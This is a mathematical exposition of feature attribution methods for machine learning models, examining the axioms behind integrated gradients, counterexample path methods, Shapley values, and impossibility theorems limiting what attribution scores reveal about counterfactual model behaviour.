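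The most direct way to check whether a jump in the attributions is faithful is to make the same change to both inputs and compare the model's responses. The change should keep the inputs realistic and be of a size the user cares about. If the responses differ about as much as the attributions do, the model treats the two inputs differently and the jump is faithful. If the responses agree, the jump comes from slopes that hold only over tiny distances.

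Other checks help to locate the cause:

- **The output score.** An unchanged class label is not enough, because the score behind it may have dropped from 0.99 to 0.6. By completeness, the attributions must then change as well.
- **The number of steps.** If the disagreement shrinks when the program uses more steps, the approximation of the integral caused at least part of it.
- **The baseline.** A jump that nearly vanishes when the baseline moves slightly, as it does for the thermometers, comes from a path that runs along a kink.

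Comparing responses can also reveal a real change that integrated gradients misses. Let s(y₂) be 0 up to y₂ = 0.995, rise linearly to 1 at y₂ = 1.005 and stay there, and let F = (y₁ − 1)·s(y₂). With baseline (0, 0), the attributions are (0, 0) at (1, 0.995) and about (0.005, −0.005) at (1, 1.005), and the output is 0 at both. The attributions barely change, but raising y₁ from 1 to 2 has no effect at the first input and raises the output by 1 at the second.

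## Do other methods satisfy the same axioms?

Integrated gradients is not the only method that satisfies the axioms, so a person can accept them without accepting integrated gradients and its sudden jumps. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness, and that among path methods only the straight line preserves symmetry. Both claims are false, and the counterexamples can give very different explanations of the same prediction.

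### What Friedman's theorem assumes

The claim about path methods relies on Friedman's cost-sharing theorem, which Sundararajan and colleagues assumed applies directly to neural networks. Lundstrom and colleagues found that the theorem has further assumptions, which neural networks do not meet.

Friedman's theorem is about rules for dividing a cost F among participants, whose demands are the input features. F is zero when all demands are zero, never decreases when a demand rises, and has continuous partial derivatives. Since F never decreases, the theorem considers only rules that never give anyone a negative share. Under these assumptions, a rule satisfies completeness, linearity and dummy exactly when it is an average of monotone path methods. The average may cover many paths, with weights that can depend on the input but not on F. The 2017 claim has to allow averages too, because an average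 of methods that satisfy the four axioms also satisfies them.

A network's output can fall as a feature rises. When the output is lower at the input than at the baseline, completeness requires at least one attribution to be negative. Attribution methods must therefore allow negative attributions, and none of the four axioms rules these out even for a function that never decreases.

### One product, several explanations

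The function $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$ rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 0.5 at the input (1, 0.5). Integrated gradients follows the straight line $x_1 = t$, $x_2 = 0.5t$ between these points and gives the attributions (0.25, 0.25).

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn describe another rule for choosing the path, in which a feature's speed depends on how far it has to travel:

$$\gamma_i(t) = x'_i + (x_i - x'_i)\,t^{(x_i - x'_i)^2}.$$

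Here the path is $(t,\; 0.5\,t^{0.25})$. Both features only ever increase, but x₂ runs ahead: when x₁ has covered a tenth of its distance, x₂ has covered 56%. The slope of F in x₁ is x₂, so

$$A_1 = \int_0^1 0.5\,t^{0.25}\,dt = 0.4, \qquad A_2 = 0.5 - 0.4 = 0.1 .$$

Feature x₁ now gets four times as much attribution as x₂, but the rule still preserves symmetry. Two features with equal baseline values and equal input values have the same exponent, so they stay equal along the path and get equal attributions for any function that treats them symmetrically.

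A path that doubles back can give x₁ a negative attribution. Suppose the path goes once around the rectangle, from (0, 0) through (1, 0), (1, 0.5) and (0, 0.5) back to (0, 0), and then goes to the input through (1, 0). The only stretch on which x₁ changes while x₂ is above zero is the one from (1, 0.5) to (0, 0.5), where x₁ falls by 1 at a slope of 0.5, so x₁ gets −0.5 and x₂ gets 1. Each further lap would move another 0.5 from x₁ to x₂. No monotone path or average of monotone paths could produce a negative attribution here, because neither slope of F is negative anywhere on the rectangle.

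Sensitivity(a) excludes only some of these paths. Lundstrom and colleagues give an example of one it excludes, which runs from (0, 0) to (1, 0) by way of (0, 1) and (1, 1). With $F = x_1(1 - x_2)$, the output rises from 0 to 1, and only x₁ differs between the two endpoints. But x₁ changes only while x₂ = 1, where the slope of F with respect to x₁ is zero, so x₂ gets all the credit and x₁ gets none, which violates the axiom.

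The way around this is to choose the path according to the endpoints. In two dimensions, use the circling path only when both features change and they do not have equal values at both ends. Use the straight line in every other case. This rule satisfies all six of the original axioms:

- Implementation invariance, linearity, dummy and completeness hold for any path, so they hold for each pair of endpoints separately.
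- Sensitivity(a) applies only when exactly one feature changes, and then the path is straight.
- Symmetry preservation applies only when the two features have equal baseline values and equal input values, and then the path is straight too.

The same gap explains why the 2017 proof about symmetry fails. The proof considers only a baseline of all zeros and an input of all ones, so all features share one value in the baseline and another in the input. In that case, symmetry preservation does force a monotone path to be straight. But for a photograph with a black baseline, symmetry preservation constrains only pixels that are exactly equally bright.

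Lerma and Lucas had found this gap in 2021. Their counterexample bends the straight line by an amount that depends on how unequal the features are. Write $d_i = x_i - x'_i$ for the change in feature i. Their path is

$$\gamma_i(t) = x'_i + t\,d_i - t(1-t)\,c\,\operatorname{sgn}(d_i), \qquad c = (x'_1 - x'_2)^2 + (x_1 - x_2)^2,$$

where sgn is the sign of the change. If the two features are equal at both ends, c is zero and the path is straight. For the product at (1, 0.5), c is 0.25 and the attributions are about (0.23, 0.27).

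The sign factor does not always make the paths monotone, although Lerma and Lucas wrote that it does. From (0, 0) to (1, 0.2), c is 0.64 and the second coordinate is $-0.44t + 0.64t^2$, which falls to about −0.08 before rising to 0.2. The path is monotone only if c is no larger than the smallest nonzero change in a feature. Lerma and Lucas are still right that requiring monotone paths would not make the uniqueness claim true, because the rule that gives (0.4, 0.1) is always monotone.

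Strengthening the symmetry axiom does not rule out other methods either. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn tried requiring that, for a function symmetric in two features, swapping their values in both the baseline and the input also swaps their attributions. The rule with exponents already meets this requirement, since it gives (0.1, 0.4) at (0.5, 1). They give another counterexample, a method that follows the straight line except between (1, 0) and (2, 1), where it moves x₁ first, and between the mirror-image points (0, 1) and (1, 2), where it moves x₂ first. For the product, moving x₁ first changes the attributions at (2, 1) from (0.5, 1.5) to (0, 2).

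Lerma and Lucas called their own counterexample artificial and did not think straight lines should be replaced without a justification. That is fair, and few users would choose a path that goes around a rectangle. But the axioms do not single out the straight line, so the argument for it has to rest on simplicity.

### Averages of paths

Shapley values also satisfy all six axioms. They average over every order in which the n features can be added, and each order traces a monotone path along the edges of the box between baseline and input, so Shapley values are an average of n! path methods.

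For $x_1x_2$ at (1, 0.5) they agree with integrated gradients. For $x_1^2x_2$ at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0) they do not. If x₁ switches first, the output stays at 0 until x₂ switches, so x₂ gets 1. If x₂ switches first, x₁ gets 1. The average is (1/2, 1/2). Integrated gradients gives

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = \int_0^1 2t\cdot t\,dt = \tfrac{2}{3}, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = \int_0^1 t^2\,dt = \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

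There are many methods between the two. Write a monotone path as $x_2 = v(x_1)$ and average it with its mirror image, the path on which the features trade places. For this function, x₁ then gets

$$\frac{2}{3} - \frac{1}{2}\int_0^1 \big(u - v(u)\big)^2\,du .$$

The integral is zero for the straight line and reaches its maximum of 1/3 when one feature switches completely before the other. By choosing v, a user can give x₁ any share from 1/2 to 2/3 without breaking any of the six axioms.

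Sundararajan and colleagues conceded that averages of attributions over several paths, such as Shapley values, also satisfy the axioms. Their example was min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives the whole output to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the straight line from baseline to input, while Shapley values give each feature 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that preferring one result over the other seemed "somewhat subjective".

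"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" objects to Shapley values on practical grounds. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, switching the pixels from baseline to photograph in just one order takes 10,000 calls to the network, far more than integrated gradients needs. The intermediate images also mix pixels from the photograph and the baseline, and may look like nothing in the training data. These are good reasons to choose integrated gradients for images, but they are much weaker for a medical model with six features, which has only 64 combinations of baseline and input values to evaluate.

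### Does every such method follow paths?

The circling path shows that the four axioms of the 2017 claim allow methods other than averages of monotone paths. Lundstrom and colleagues asked whether every method the axioms allow is an average of paths, monotone or not.

They proved a partial result for functions whose slopes exist everywhere. Linearity and dummy are enough to make the attribution of feature i depend only on the endpoints and the slope in feature i. Suppose F and G have the same slope in feature i at every point. Then F − G does not depend on feature i, so by dummy the feature's attribution for F − G is zero. By linearity, the feature's attribution is therefore the same for F and G.

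They conjecture that a method satisfies the four axioms exactly when it is an average of path methods whose paths have bounded length. Without the bound, the average may not exist. For the product on the unit square, suppose the path makes two laps of the square in one direction with probability 1/2, four in the other direction with probability 1/4, eight in the first direction with probability 1/8, and so on. Each term shifts the average by 1, in alternating directions, so the sum does not converge.

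Lundstrom and colleagues left the conjecture open. For networks built from smooth functions, a small construction shows that it is false. Choose a number c and add a correction to integrated gradients:

$$A_1 = \mathrm{IG}_1 + c\,\frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial x_1\,\partial x_2}(0,0), \qquad A_2 = \mathrm{IG}_2 - c\,\frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial x_1\,\partial x_2}(0,0).$$

The mixed second derivative measures how fast the slope in x₁ changes as x₂ rises. The two corrections cancel in the sum, so completeness holds. Taking derivatives preserves weighted sums, so linearity holds. If F ignores either feature, the mixed derivative is zero, so the dummy axiom holds. The formula uses only F, so implementation invariance holds.

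Yet no average over paths of bounded length gives these attributions, because an attribution on a path of length R is at most R times the steepest slope. The function $\sin(kx_1)\sin(kx_2)/k$ never has a slope above 1 in either feature, but its mixed derivative at (0, 0) is k, so the correction grows without limit as k increases. For the product at (1, 0.5), where the mixed derivative is 1, setting c = 0.15 reproduces (0.4, 0.1) and c = −0.75 reproduces (−0.5, 1). The construction does not carry over directly to ReLU networks, whose second derivatives may not exist.

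### Ruling out unearned negative attributions

Friedman's theorem excludes these methods by requiring non-negative shares. Lundstrom and colleagues restore a weaker version of that requirement that works for networks. Their axiom, *non-decreasing positivity*, requires every attribution to be non-negative if the function never falls on any monotone path from baseline to input. The product never falls on any such path from (0, 0) to (1, 0.5), so the axiom excludes the method that gives x₁ an attribution of −0.5.

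With this axiom the uniqueness claim about path methods becomes true in its broader form. For functions with continuous slopes, a method satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and non-decreasing positivity exactly when it is an average of monotone path methods. The proof turns any function into a cost function and back:

1. Only the function's behaviour in the box between baseline and input can matter. If G and H agree there, then neither G − H nor H − G ever falls on a monotone path, so neither can have a negative attribution. By linearity their attributions are opposites, so they are all zero.
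2. Shift the features so that the baseline is zero, and reverse any feature that decreases towards the input.
3. Add a linear function steep enough that the sum never decreases. For −x₁x₂ on the way to (1, 0.5), adding 0.5x₁ + x₂ is enough.
4. Friedman's theorem now applies to the sum. Completeness and dummy fix the attributions of the linear part (0.5 for each feature in the example), and linearity lets us subtract them.

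Lundstrom and colleagues extend the result to ReLU networks, provided that the attribution is defined and almost none of the paths in the average run along a kink for part of their length.

Two later uniqueness claims had the same flaw. Shawn Xu and colleagues claimed in 2020 that only path methods satisfy dummy, linearity, completeness and affine scale invariance (attributions don't change when input, baseline and model are converted to new units). But stretching a single looping path to fit the box between each baseline and input gives a method that satisfies all four axioms. Its attributions for $x_1x_2^2$ at (1, 1) are (−2/3, 5/3), which no average of monotone paths can produce. Sundararajan and Najmi argued that any linear method with affine scale invariance is a difference of two cost-sharing solutions. A counterexample with one feature is the method that reports F(x′) − F(x), the correct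 attribution with its sign reversed, which meets both conditions. Both claims become true if non-decreasing positivity is also required.

The axiom is easy to accept for input features. If moving any feature towards its input value never lowers the output, no feature should get a negative score. The axiom is less obvious for neurons inside a network, because a hidden neuron's activity may rise and then fall as a photograph brightens from black to its actual level. *Conductance*, a version of integrated gradients for neurons, accumulates slopes along the path that this activity follows. Lundstrom and colleagues take conductance as a sign that non-monotone path methods can be useful.

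### Four sets of axioms that single out integrated gradients

The axiom still leaves Shapley values, the rule with exponents and everything between them. In 2025 Lundstrom and Razaviyayn gave four sets of conditions that leave only integrated gradients:

1. The method follows a single monotone path, preserves symmetry and satisfies affine scale invariance.
2. The method satisfies completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance and proportionality.
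3. The method satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and symmetric monotonicity.
4. The method satisfies linearity, divides products of powers in proportion to the exponents, and is continuous under Taylor approximation.

All four presuppose implementation invariance, because they treat a method as something that acts on the function F.

The rule that gives (0.4, 0.1) fails **affine scale invariance**. If x₂ is recorded in units half the size, its input value becomes 1 instead of 0.5 and the model becomes $z_1z_2/2$. Both features then go from 0 to 1, so the rule takes the straight line and the attributions are (0.25, 0.25). The prediction is the same, but the change of units has reduced x₁'s attribution by more than a third.

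The general proof works the same way. For any input and baseline, we can rescale the features so that each one that changes goes from 0 to 1. A monotone path must then be straight to preserve symmetry, and it stays straight when we convert back to the original units.

| Method (all satisfy the six original axioms in two dimensions) | $x_1x_2$ at (1, 0.5) | $x_1^2x_2$ at (1, 1) | Non-decreasing positivity | Affine scale invariance |
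|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | (0.25, 0.25) | (2/3, 1/3) | yes | yes |
| Path with exponents | (0.4, 0.1) | (2/3, 1/3) | yes | no |
| Circling path where the axioms allow it | (−0.5, 1) | (2/3, 1/3) | no | no |
| Average over both orders | (0.25, 0.25) | (1/2, 1/2) | yes | yes |

There is good reason to require affine scale invariance when the features are ages and blood pressures, because each column's unit is arbitrary. The case is weaker for pixels, which share a unit. The rule with exponents depends only on the ratio of the squared changes, so shifting the features or rescaling them all by the same factor leaves its attributions at (0.4, 0.1). It fails the axiom only because rescaling one feature relative to another changes its attributions.

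The single-path requirement is harder to defend. Shapley values preserve symmetry and satisfy affine scale invariance, so only this requirement excludes them. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn motivate it by the fact that a single path takes less computation. That is a reason to use a method, but it does not make the attributions more accurate.

The proportionality axiom applies to models whose output depends only on the sum of the features. If the baseline is zero, each feature's attribution must be proportional to its value. For example, if the return on a joint investment depends only on the total invested, each investor should receive a share proportional to the money they put in.

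In the earlier example, the network's output rises with x₁ + x₂ until the sum reaches 1 and then stays constant. At (3, 1), integrated gradients gives (0.75, 0.25), as proportionality requires. Shapley values give (0.5, 0.5), because either feature alone is enough to reach the maximum. If the features are alarms, either of which would have called the fire brigade, equal credit looks at least as sensible as proportional credit.

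Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality seems at first more natural for cost sharing than for machine learning. It becomes more relevant when combined with affine scale invariance. A logistic regression adds up weighted features to get a raw score, then converts that score to a probability. Rescaling each feature by its weight makes the score a plain sum, so under the two axioms each feature's share of the change in probability must be proportional to its contribution to the raw score. Many analysts already read a logistic regression this way, so they have reason to accept proportionality, but someone who wants to know which features would have sufficed alone does not.

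**Symmetric monotonicity** compares features by their attribution per unit, which is a feature's attribution divided by its change from the baseline. If the slope of F in feature i is never greater than the slope of G in feature j anywhere between baseline and input, the attribution per unit of i in F must be no greater than that of j in G. The axiom also requires features that do not change to get zero attribution. Peyton Young used the same idea for cost sharing in 1985.

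The axiom determines the attribution to x₂ in $x_1^2x_2$. The slope of this function in x₂ is $x_1^2$, which is also the slope of $x_1^3/3$ in x₁. Since $x_1^3/3$ depends on x₁ alone, dummy and completeness assign the function's whole rise, 1/3, to x₁. Both features change by 1 and the slopes are equal everywhere, so the axiom requires x₂ to get 1/3 in $x_1^2x_2$ as well, which the Shapley value of 1/2 violates.

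The axiom excludes other averages of monotone path methods only when it compares different features. If i and j are the same feature, every such average satisfies it, because the attribution per unit is then an average of that feature's slopes. Comparing slopes across features makes sense for two pixels, but less sense for age and blood sugar, where the slopes are in risk per year and risk per mg/dL, and whether one is "no greater" than the other depends on the units. Integrated gradients satisfies the axiom in any units, but the user has no obvious reason to require it when features are measured in different units.

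For ReLU networks, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn either add non-decreasing positivity or restate the axiom with small finite changes in place of slopes.

Their example is $F = (x_1 - x'_1)^{100}(x_2 - x'_2)$, with both features 2 above the baseline, so the output is $2^{101}$. Shapley values split this equally between the two features, which they consider naive. Integrated gradients gives 100/101 of the output to x₁ and 1/101 to x₂, in proportion to the factors' exponents.

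This rule has some support, since moving x₁ 1% further from its baseline multiplies the output by about 2.7, while doing the same to x₂ raises it by 1%. But returning either feature to its baseline reduces the output to zero, which favours an equal split. The rule is also the integrated gradients formula applied to such products, so a user who accepts it has already accepted most of the conclusion.

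The other condition extends the rule from products to general functions. A Taylor polynomial centred on the baseline approximates a function near that point by a sum of products of powers. The condition requires the attributions for these polynomials to approach the attributions for the function as more terms are added. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn justify it by stating that the polynomials converge across the whole domain for every analytic function (one that equals its Taylor series near each point), but the Taylor series of the sigmoid $1/(1 + e^{-x})$ around 0 diverges once x exceeds π. For a one-feature sigmoid model with baseline 0 and input 4, the attributions for the polynomials therefore diverge, while completeness fixes the attribution for the sigmoid at about 0.48. Integrated gradients fails the condition there, as does any complete method. The result needs a restriction to functions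 whose series converges on the whole box between baseline and input.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think a single best attribution method is unlikely. They read the added axioms as describing when integrated gradients is preferable, and do not claim that everyone should accept them. Sarpong and Commey treat choosing a method as a modelling decision about which axioms to keep. For a table with mixed units and a model close to a logistic regression, affine scale invariance and proportionality are good reasons to use integrated gradients. When the question is which features were jointly necessary, the case for Shapley values is at least as good.

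### The baseline remains a free choice

People also use integrated gradients to measure how strongly the features in one hidden layer affect those in the next. Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post defending this use, repeats the claim that Friedman's theorem leaves only path methods and their averages, so its argument has the same gap in its assumptions as the theorem. It then adds an axiom for hidden layers. The axes used to describe a layer's activation vector are largely arbitrary. If we rotate them until the vector lies along one axis, that axis should get the whole attribution. A path that leaves that axis would give some attribution to the others. The argument is weak for inputs such as age and blood pressure, whose axes have meaning.

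Apollo Research also reports having no principled way to choose the baseline. Two candidates are zero and the average activation over a dataset. But a layer's average activation usually differs from what the network computes when the previous layer is set to its average, so using averages as baselines in every layer makes the totals inconsistent from one layer to the next.

None of the four sets of axioms helps us choose a baseline, because each takes the baseline as given. Averaging over a distribution of baselines still leaves us to choose the distribution. Lundstrom and colleagues restate the axioms for that case, and the averaged version of integrated gradients satisfies them for any distribution. The axioms therefore allow all three baselines that gave different explanations of x₁x₂ at (1, 1).

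## What does a score tell you about how the model would behave if the feature changed?

People often look at attributions to learn what would happen if a feature changed. A rejected loan applicant wonders whether a higher income would help, and a radiologist wonders whether a network would still predict disease without the watermark on an X-ray. Attribution methods disagree about how to divide credit among features, but if a model has only one feature, every complete method gives it the same score. Even then, the score can mislead people about what would happen if that feature changed.

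Take four functions of one feature, with baseline 0 and input 1:

| Function | Attribution | Slope at the input | Effect of raising x from 1 to 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 | +0.10 |
| 2x − x² | 1 | 0 | −0.01 |
| 3x − 2x² | 1 | −1 | −0.12 |
| x² − x | 0 | 1 | +0.11 |

Completeness requires these attributions, because with one feature the attribution must equal F(1) − F(0), which does not depend on the slope at 1. Integrated gradients computes this difference by averaging the slope from 0 to 1. For 3x − 2x², the slope falls steadily from 3 to −1, so the average is 1 even though the output is falling at the input.

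Any other combination of attribution and slope is possible too. The function ax + c(x² − x) has an attribution of a and a slope of a + c at the input, where c can be any number.

Adding features that the model ignores makes no difference. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) proves that if a model depends on only one of its features, then under the completeness and dummy axioms that feature gets the whole change in output and the others get zero. Shapley values and all path methods therefore give the same scores.

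### Inference as a hypothesis test

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove a general version of this problem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in January 2024). They study *counterfactual model behaviour*, the outputs a model would give if a feature moved to other values within a distance δ of its current one. In the main theorem, the other features stay fixed.

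"Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution" treats the user's reasoning as a hypothesis test. Suppose the user wants to know whether raising an applicant's income would raise or lower their credit score. The models whose score rises with income near this applicant form the set $\mathcal{F}_0$, and those whose score falls form $\mathcal{F}_1$. The user sees only the attributions $A(f)$ of the model $f$ and applies a rule $h$ to them, which gives the probability of concluding that the score falls. The rule can be anything from checking the sign of one attribution to a complicated function of all of them.

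Two numbers measure how good the rule is:

$$\mathrm{Spec}(h) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal{F}_0}\big[1 - h(A(f))\big], \qquad \mathrm{Sens}(h) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal{F}_1} h(A(f)).$$

Specificity is the probability of a correct answer on the rising model that the rule handles worst, and sensitivity is the same probability for the falling model it handles worst. (Sensitivity here is the term from medical testing, unrelated to the axioms of that name.) A user who ignores the attributions and says "falls" with probability τ gets a specificity of 1 − τ and a sensitivity of τ. These always sum to 1, so a rule is useful only if its sum exceeds 1.

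### The theorem and its proof

The theorem applies to methods with two properties. The first is completeness, extended to allow an average over several baselines. The second concerns models that are sums of one-feature functions, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, and requires feature j to get the attribution it would get if $f_j$ were the whole model. Bilodeau and colleagues call this property "linear", but *additivity* is a less confusing name because the linearity axiom is a different condition, about weighted sums of models. Any method that satisfies linearity, dummy and completeness is also additive, because linearity splits the model into its parts, dummy gives feature j no attribution from the parts that don't involve it, and completeness determines its attribution from $f_j$. The theorem therefore covers integrated gradients, Shapley values and the unusual path methods that satisfy the original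 axioms.

There are also two assumptions:

- **The baseline.** The feature's baseline value lies outside the interval from $x_j - \delta$ to $x_j + \delta$. If there are several baselines, some of them must lie outside it.
- **The model class.** The class contains every function that follows the behaviour in question inside the interval and continues outside it with two linear pieces. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this when the behaviour itself is piecewise linear.

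A black pixel with a black baseline violates the assumption about the baseline, but this doesn't help a user of integrated gradients, because the method always gives such a pixel a score of zero.

Now fix an input, a feature, a distance δ and a baseline, and choose any two behaviours $g_0$ and $g_1$ on the interval. Let $\mathcal{F}_0$ contain the models that follow $g_0$ there and $\mathcal{F}_1$ those that follow $g_1$. Then for every complete and additive method and every rule h,

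$$\mathrm{Spec}(h) \le 1 - \mathrm{Sens}(h).$$

So no rule can guarantee better results than guessing, whichever two behaviours the user wants to tell apart.

The proof changes the model away from the input, where its output still affects the attribution but the question doesn't apply. Suppose the baseline is 0, the input is 1 and δ = 0.1. The function $f_0(x) = x$ rises near the input and gets an attribution of 1. A second function, $f_1$, follows a straight line of slope 11/9 from the origin to (0.9, 1.1), then equals $2 - x$ for x from 0.9 to 1.1. It falls near the input, but it is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so its attribution is also 1.

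Any rule the user applies returns "falls" with the same probability p for both functions, so it is right about $f_0$ with probability 1 − p and about $f_1$ with probability p. These probabilities add up to 1. Knowing the prediction as well doesn't help, because both functions output 1 at the input. Any other attribution could be produced by changing the slope of the joining line.

Two models can share an attribution because a short list of numbers can't describe a whole network. The theorem matters because those models can differ in how they respond when the feature changes, which is what the user wants to know. Limiting how steep the models may be doesn't make it valid to infer that response from the score, since the slopes in this example never exceed 11/9.

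### Recourse and spurious features

*Algorithmic recourse* means telling people what they could change to get a better decision. Bilodeau and colleagues study an easy version, where the user only has to say whether raising or lowering one feature would give a higher output on average. The two functions above show that a positive attribution isn't enough to answer this question.

A *spurious feature* is one the model should ignore, such as the watermark. To test whether the model ignores it, the user has to distinguish a model whose output stays constant near the input from one whose output changes by at least some amount ε. The theorem rules out a reliable test here too. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an example of the inference this undermines. A study of clinical trials by Ruishan Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival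 results.

By the dummy axiom, a nonzero attribution for the watermark proves that the model depends on it somewhere. For integrated gradients, that dependence must occur on the line from the baseline to the input. But the model's output may not change when the watermark in this X-ray changes slightly, and the model may depend on the watermark even if its attribution is zero.

Bilodeau and colleagues study how often the attribution and the slope have opposite signs for the models $ax^n - x$ at x = 1, where n is at least 2 and a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They prove that the probability is between 1/4 and 1/2. However, the proof assumes that the baseline values average zero and their n-th powers average more than 1/2, which is impossible with a single baseline. Baselines of −0.9 and 0.9 with equal weight meet both conditions for n = 2, and the signs then disagree for about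 31% of models.

With a single baseline of 0, the attribution is a − 1 and the slope is na − 1, so the signs disagree when a lies between 1/n and 1. This happens for about 15% of models when n = 2, and the share approaches 34% as n grows. Ordinary integrated gradients can therefore have an error rate below the published range, but the rate is still substantial for such simple functions.

### Experiments on eight datasets

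Training might produce networks that are easier to interpret than the ones in the proof. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues used five tabular datasets (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location in *E. coli* and abalone age) and three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random seeds and drew 20 test examples. Accuracy ranged from 80% to 100%, except on abalone age, a numerical prediction with a mean squared error of 4.5.

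They found the right answers by running the networks on altered copies of each example. For each feature, they made 20 copies, changing the feature's value by up to 10% of its range in either direction. In the recourse test, the right answer was the direction with the higher average output. In the test for spurious features, the network counted as sensitive to a feature if its output varied more than in 80% of comparable cases. For images, they treated each pixel as a feature and sampled ten pixels.

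The user decided by comparing the attribution (or its size, in the test for spurious features) with a threshold. Varying the threshold traces a curve of correct detections against false alarms, and guessing produces the diagonal. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, stayed close to the diagonal in almost all the experiments. On some of the tables, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a linear model to nearby outputs, did much better. These three methods use only the model's behaviour near the input. On the images, every method was close to guessing. These comparisons are judgements by eye from plotted curves.

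The recourse test puts integrated gradients at an unnecessary disadvantage. For the tabular data, one of its two baselines was the average of each feature. Suppose a linear model outputs 2 times the difference between an applicant's income and the average, and the applicant's income is 1 unit below average. The attribution is 2 × (−1) = −2, which under the rule means the applicant should lower their income, although raising it would raise the output. If incomes are spread symmetrically around the average, this rule does no better than guessing, even on linear models. SHAP has the same problem, because for a linear model it also multiplies the weight by the distance from the average.

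Dividing the attribution by $x_i - x'_i$ would remove the problem, because it gives the average slope. Using the other baseline, the minimum of each feature, would also remove it, because then no feature is below its baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues found that the minimum generally worked better than the average, but its curves were still often close to the diagonal. Those curves are the better evidence that the difficulty goes beyond the sign. The theorem still holds with either change, because it allows any rule, including one that divides the attribution in this way.

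### Querying the model directly

The right answers in these experiments came from changing the feature and running the network, and Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users do the same. They prove that this works for finding spurious features if the output never changes faster than L per unit of input. With n queries, some test never raises a false alarm and has a sensitivity of

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n .$$

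Suppose L = 1 and the user wants to know whether changing one feature by up to 0.05 can move the output by 0.01. The formula gives 92% for five queries, but five queries at 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.05 settle the question. If the output moves by 0.01 anywhere in the interval, the nearest query is at most 0.005 away and must show a change of at least 0.005.

The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten pixels of a watermark and the same tolerances, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that roughly 20,000 queries give a sensitivity above 90%. Testing the pixels one at a time would take only 50 queries, but it would miss an effect that appears only when several change together. The number of queries also depends on L, which is rarely known for a deep network and may be large.

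People seeking recourse usually need far fewer queries, because they can change only a few things. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) scores a feature by the fraction of permitted changes to it that would get the applicant approved. In its example, an applicant has three loans and no guarantor. Cutting the loans to two or to none leads to approval, but cutting them to one does not, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor always leads to approval, so having a guarantor scores 1.

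They compared this with SHAP and LIME on three lending datasets. On one, from the credit-scoring company FICO, a logistic regression turned down 56.1% of 5,842 people. Of those refused, 41.0% could have reversed the decision by changing one feature, 36.8% needed to change several, and 22.2% could not reverse it. Yet 77.3% of the SHAP explanations and 92.7% of the LIME explanations, each listing four features, included no feature that could have reversed the decision by itself.

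Those explanations failed because they listed features that people cannot change or that could not move the score far enough, not because of the reversals used in the theorem's proof. A logistic regression can't contain such reversals, since it responds to each feature in one direction only. Removing the unchangeable features lowered the SHAP figure only slightly, to 70.3%. Cheon and colleagues did not test integrated gradients, but its formula also does not depend on which changes are possible or where the approval threshold lies.

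Querying the model can also find patterns that can't be captured in one number. In another dataset, an applicant was using 99% of the available credit. A more complex model would have approved the loan if the applicant had been using 66%, but not 55%.

### How far the result reaches

The theorem is a worst-case result. For any rule, a rich class of models contains one on which the rule fails, but a user's trained network may not be like that model. To rely on the attribution, the user needs reason to think that the slope near the input resembles the slope further back along the path.

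A limit on how fast the gradient changes provides such a reason. If the gradient is Lipschitz continuous with constant L, then

$$\left|\frac{\mathrm{IG}_i(x)}{x_i - x'_i} - \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(x)\right| \le \frac{L\,\|x - x'\|}{2}.$$

A feature's score divided by its change from the baseline is the average slope for that feature on the line from the baseline x′ to the input x. If the slope changes by at most L per unit of distance, then the slope a fraction α of the way along the line differs from the slope at the input by at most L(1 − α)‖x − x′‖. Since 1 − α averages 1/2, the average slope differs from the slope at the input by at most L‖x − x′‖/2. For 3x − 2x² with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, L is 4, so the bound is 2. The average slope is 1 and the slope at the input is −1, so the difference equals the bound. With the same L and distance, an average slope above 2 would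 have guaranteed that the output was still rising at the input.

A model with a handful of features and gentle curvature may meet this condition, but it is not realistically met for a photograph with a black baseline. Suppose an image has 150,528 colour values, all at half brightness, and the network's output rises by 1 from the baseline to the image, with equal attributions. The average slope for each value is about 0.000013 and the distance from black is about 194, so L would have to be below roughly 0.00000014 to guarantee the signs.

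The plain gradient also needs a condition of this kind. Bilodeau and colleagues claim that it perfectly identifies whether a model responds to sufficiently small changes, which holds if the gradient of every model in the class changes slowly enough. Without that condition the claim fails, because they fix the size of the changes before considering the models. For any fixed size, a function can be flat at the input and turn steep halfway to the edge of the interval, so its gradient at the input is the same as a constant function's. The functions in the opening table satisfy a limit on how fast the gradient changes, with L at most 4, but their attributions still fail to reveal the slope.

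Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, reach a similar conclusion about gradients with a different argument. They start with all the functions the model might be, given its prediction, and ask whether the explanation narrows them to a simpler set. They count a set as simpler if its functions are worse at fitting random labels. For linear models, the prediction and the gradient together determine the whole function, so the gradient is highly informative. For the class of all differentiable functions with bounded outputs, the gradient is not informative at all, because changing a function only in a tiny region around the input can give it any gradient there.

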